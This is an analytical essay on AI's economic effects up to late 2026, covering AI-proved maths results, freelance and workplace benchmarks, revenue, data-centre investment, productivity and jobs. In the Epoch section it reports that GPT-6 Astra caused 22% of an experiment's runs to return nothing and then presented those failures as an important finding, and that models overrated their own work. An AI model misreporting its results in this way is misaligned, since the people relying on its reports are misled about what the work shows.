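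Some AI companies think faster growth is worth planning for. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an "extreme change" scenario in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030. If that gain took four years, it would add about seven percentage points to annual growth. This is well above what the surveyed AI experts expected, but far below Cotra's threshold.

The economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario seem low, judging by the bottleneck example. A 25% larger economy would require AI to automate an extra fifth of all tasks and the displaced workers to move to the rest, or perhaps an extra quarter of tasks, allowing for people who leave the labour force. But in this scenario AI can do most tasks as cheaply and reliably as people by 2030. For the forecast to be right, firms would have to leave much of that ability unused for twenty years, or the remaining tasks would have to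 be very hard to expand even with many more people doing them. Electricity took even longer to produce large economic gains, but AI that could replace an employee at the same cost and reliability might well spread faster.

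## What AI had changed by late 2026

The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey had all given their forecasts by February 2026, seven months before AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem. AI has since become much better at mathematics and at some kinds of paid work, but this is hard to see in national statistics.

Figures about AI measure different things. Test results measure only what AI is able to do. If a company spends $1 million on AI tools that its staff never open, spending on AI goes up but use doesn't. If the staff then start using the tools every day to write longer emails, use goes up too, but the company still produces no more than before. Only a change in what it produces, or in whom it employs, would be an effect of AI.

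### Three famous problems in eleven weeks

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could ever develop infinite speeds. In September OpenAI proved that it can, if a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on 20 November. Their proof, which also relied heavily on AI, needs no outside force.

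On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula estimates how many there are below any given number. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured a tight limit on the estimate's error. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers within a day, and it passed.

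Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The problem concerns two similar sums, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In larger grids the determinant's minus signs allow shortcuts, so a computer can find it in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the grid's width. The proofs establish that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of the width. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this, "for now", the year's most important result in the field.

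### How much of a scientist's work this is

Karnofsky's condition about science requires AI to develop a technology that transforms the world, doing all the work of human scientists without their help. The proofs are strong evidence of ability but meet only part of that condition.

People contributed to at least some of these results. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account. He started in a simpler area of mathematics, then steered the search towards an area where he might be able to combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. His account sounds like a partnership between two strong mathematicians. OpenAI's agents seem to have worked more independently, but Buckmaster says the company took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen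 that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied one of the central ideas.

Mathematicians also want to know why something is true, and a good proof usually gives them methods they can use elsewhere. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Until somebody extracts usable methods from the proof, mathematicians have mainly gained certainty. That certainty has some value because many theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, but people who needed those theorems could already act as though it were true.

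Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI because agents can try thousands of approaches and keep whatever passes the checker. Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that people have to make sure the theorem in Lean is the one they meant to prove. That is far less work than reading 17 million lines. Chemists and biologists have no such checker, so they have to run experiments.

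A laboratory result from the same month is much less spectacular but informative. OpenAI used GPT-6.2 to design the shapes of new proteins that might attach to five chosen targets in the body. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reports that laboratories made and tested 322 of these proteins, and 35 of them, or about 11%, attached to their targets. Whether that is a good rate depends on how hard the targets were.

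The novelty is that a general-purpose model produced the designs. AlphaFold only does biology, whereas GPT-6.2 also writes code and answers emails. The result is therefore evidence of generality as well as skill, although specialised biology models still helped to supply the sequences and choose the candidates. The medical value of the designs is still largely unknown, because a protein that attaches to its target may do nothing useful there or may be harmful, and finding out would take years of trials.

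AI can now do some parts of a scientist's job better than almost all scientists. Nobody has yet shown that it can do the whole job, from choosing the question to producing a technology people use, and mathematical proofs were never likely to drive a new industrial revolution.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is the best-known attempt to test AI on work that people have paid for. It contains 240 completed freelance projects from 23 fields, such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the accompanying files and the freelancer's finished work.

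An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human judges compare their work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as at least equally good. The score is the percentage of projects that pass. An agent gets no credit for a half-finished building plan, so the index is much stricter than a test that awards marks for each correct step.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed six projects, for a score of 2.5%. Scale AI, which helped create the index, calculated that this work would have earned $1,720. All the projects together were worth more than $140,000, so Manus completed only about 1.2% of the work by value. Its successes were mostly on the cheaper projects.

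Scale AI also examined why agents failed and found that in 45.6% of failures the work wasn't good enough for a client. Another 35.7% involved incomplete or unusable files, including videos that stopped early and empty folders. These file problems have less to do with skill than with finishing and checking the work, which may be one reason scores could rise so quickly.

In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects, more than sixteen times the best score thirteen months earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%, about half as much.

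The index measures AI's ability to do paid work, but no client bought anything from the agents. It also leaves out projects that require talking with the client or working with a team, which excludes a large part of most jobs. A client who uses AI doesn't know in advance which 41% of the projects will turn out well.

Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a job. An AI attempt costs $20, checking it takes $100 worth of the client's time, and the client hires the freelancer whenever the attempt fails. With a 41.3% success rate, the average cost is $120 plus 58.7% of $500, or about $414, which saves the client 17%. If checking costs $200 instead, the average rises to about $514, and hiring the freelancer straight away is cheaper. With a 2.5% success rate, trying the AI first loses money in both cases. A large rise in ability can therefore save some clients a modest amount and others nothing.

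### Work at a research organisation

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders checked the results against a list of requirements Epoch would expect an employee to meet. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

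Each of those tasks still counted as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a pilot experiment that Astra ran on other AI models. Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. In another task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

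Newer models did no better at finishing a task to the required standard. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they scored almost the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models also tended to rate their own work above better work by people, which is a serious weakness in any system that has to check its own work.

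One reason AI can match freelancers on 41% of projects but employees on none is that an employee standard with many requirements is very hard to meet in full. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one independently, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. At 98% for each requirement, it would meet all ten 82% of the time. A fairly small improvement on individual requirements could therefore greatly increase the number of whole tasks a company hands over.

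The design of Epoch's test also pushes the result towards zero. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once AI has mastered them will always consist mostly of tasks AI can't do. Eleven tasks from one research organisation can't represent office work in general, so the result is good evidence that the best models couldn't replace Epoch's researchers in November, but weak evidence about whether they could replace staff at an insurance company, for example.

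### What customers pay

Customers are willing to pay for AI that makes mistakes. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year before. Together, that is an annual rate of about $108 billion. The total is approximate, partly because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through its partners and OpenAI seems not to.

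To see how much of the world's work AI revenue could represent, we can compare it with what workers earn. Davidson estimates that the world spends roughly $50 trillion a year on labour. American workers probably earn around $17 trillion of that, if they receive a little over half of the country's output.

| | Amount per year | Multiple of the two companies' revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $108 billion | 1 |
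| US investment in data centres and their equipment | $840 billion | 8 |
| Pay of American workers | About $17 trillion | 160 |
| Pay of all the world's workers | About $50 trillion | 460 |

The two companies' revenue is therefore about 0.2% of the world's pay. AI might do a larger share of the world's work than that, because it is often much cheaper than a person. If every dollar of revenue replaced ten dollars' worth of labour, AI would be doing about 2% of the world's paid work. That is probably still an overestimate, since a lot of the revenue comes from people who use AI to help with their own jobs.

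Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% in the third quarter, a rate that would multiply it almost fivefold in a year. At that rate, it would exceed the combined pay of all the world's workers in a little over four years. Either growth will slow a great deal before then, or AI will become transformative by almost any definition. Growth may already be slowing. Anthropic's revenue had grown by about 144% in the previous quarter, and The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had hardly changed in two months.

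### Building data centres

Investment in data centres is a far larger sum, but it doesn't measure AI's effect on the economy. Building a data centre adds to GDP during construction, whether or not anyone uses it later. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) presents a projection that the buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63% of American GDP a year. That would make it larger, relative to the economy, than the railway boom.

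Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that the data-centre buildout had raised American GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare the actual economy with one in which data-centre investment had stayed on its earlier trend. The extra investment came to 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't count towards American output.

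Rising share prices have had about as much effect as the construction. Investors have bid up the shares of companies that build or supply data centres, and people who own those shares feel richer and spend more. Together, the two effects amount to 0.6% of GDP and have lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. If the boom ends, Furman expects the process to reverse and growth to be about half a percentage point lower in the following year, which is well short of a recession.

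These estimates come from one model and measure changes in the level of GDP over roughly two years, so the effect on annual growth was even smaller. In *What If?*, Furman warns that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses and may understate them because its estimates are based on calmer times. Even doubled, the estimated effect would be tiny compared with any growth test for transformative AI.

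The calculation also leaves out everything people do with the data centres once they are running, so economists need other evidence to judge whether AI makes workers more productive.

Some of AI's side effects are easier to see. Federal Reserve staff find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that demand from data centres has raised the prices of memory chips and other equipment. Software has become more expensive too, and together these increases were large enough to raise overall inflation. Furman notes that spending on commercial construction other than data centres and power has fallen by 13% in a year, after adjusting for costs. Higher interest rates may explain some of that, and he expects the boom to push rates up.

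### Signs of higher productivity

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. But most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, according to Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June. Neither finding measures how much more people produce.

American productivity has grown faster in recent years, and some people see this as evidence of AI's effect. Carollo and colleagues think the faster growth mostly has other causes, because it began before generative AI spread. They expect AI to have large effects eventually and think most of the transition is still to come.

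Furman sees a small contribution from AI to productivity already, though he calls the signs "debatable and not large". In July he told a Chinese business newspaper that American labour productivity had grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, and that AI had perhaps contributed 0.5 percentage points in total (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). If all of that came after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, it amounts to less than 0.2 points a year.

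Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the same newspaper that he saw no AI miracle in the figures. He found that productivity growth had slowed in 2026, and that productivity was falling after he adjusted for the amount of equipment workers had. Furman, by contrast, thought productivity growth had recently picked up a little. Economists looking at the same country in the same month can disagree about the direction of change because any contribution from AI is smaller than the normal fluctuations in the statistics.

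Furman's explanation is that the average combines three kinds of firm. Most haven't really adopted AI. Others have assigned many employees to work on it but have gained little so far, so their measured productivity has fallen, as in the J-curve. Perhaps 10% have learned to use it and gained a lot. If he is right, productivity could rise considerably even if AI stopped improving, because the other firms could copy the successful ones. He forecasts that annual productivity growth will rise from about 1.5% to 2.5%, and he rejects the idea of 10%.

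That would be a valuable improvement. It would be a disappointment only to people who expected a new industrial revolution this decade.

### Missing jobs

Employment figures might show AI's effects sooner, because a company can stop hiring before it has learned to produce more. A November report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, finds that America has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) explain that this shortfall has appeared as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment.

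White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. The figure of 1.5 million "missing jobs" also includes 800,000 jobs that would exist if the old trend had continued, so it does not mean that 1.5 million people were sacked. If employers were hiring unusually fast before the pandemic, that trend is too steep and the figure is too high.

The report suggests AI as a possible cause, but April 2023 was only five months after ChatGPT's launch, when hardly any firms had reorganised their work around AI. Interest rates had also risen sharply during 2022, which discouraged hiring. Mihov thinks companies that blame AI for their job cuts mostly hired too many people during and after the pandemic. He adds that demand for radiologists has risen, even though AI can read scans, because each radiologist can now handle more of them. It is therefore unclear how much of the 1.5 million change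 in employment was caused by AI.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen offered more direct evidence in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers. Since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The 13% is a relative decline, which could result, for example, from an 8% fall in the young workers' employment and a 6% rise in the comparison group, so it doesn't mean that 13% of the young workers were laid off.

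Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared workers within the same firms, so a bad year for a whole company can't explain the result. Higher interest rates could still explain part of it if they made firms cut back on junior programmers more than on other junior staff. The researchers also classified jobs by how well AI could do their tasks, but didn't observe whether each employer used AI.

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. People who used chatbots saved about 3% of their working time on average. Yet their pay and hours had hardly changed compared with those of people who didn't use them, and employers who encouraged chatbot use differed little from those who didn't. If AI were already replacing workers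 on a large scale, the effect ought to show up in these comparisons.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. If young people hold a tenth of the jobs in an occupation and their employment falls by 13%, that alone reduces total employment by only 1.3%, which is easy to miss in an average across all ages. A company that stops recruiting graduates may also leave the pay and hours of its existing staff unchanged. Another possibility is that Danish and American employers behaved differently. Both studies mostly concern the chatbots of 2023 to 2025, so they provide little evidence about agents that can complete a freelancer's whole project.

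In the Federal Reserve paper, Carollo and colleagues take a position between them. They see some evidence that AI has affected early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but describe the overall effects as small and mixed. To settle whether AI is the cause, researchers would need payroll records from 2026 that also show which firms use AI heavily. If those firms had cut graduate hiring much more than similar firms that barely use AI, interest rates would be an unlikely explanation.
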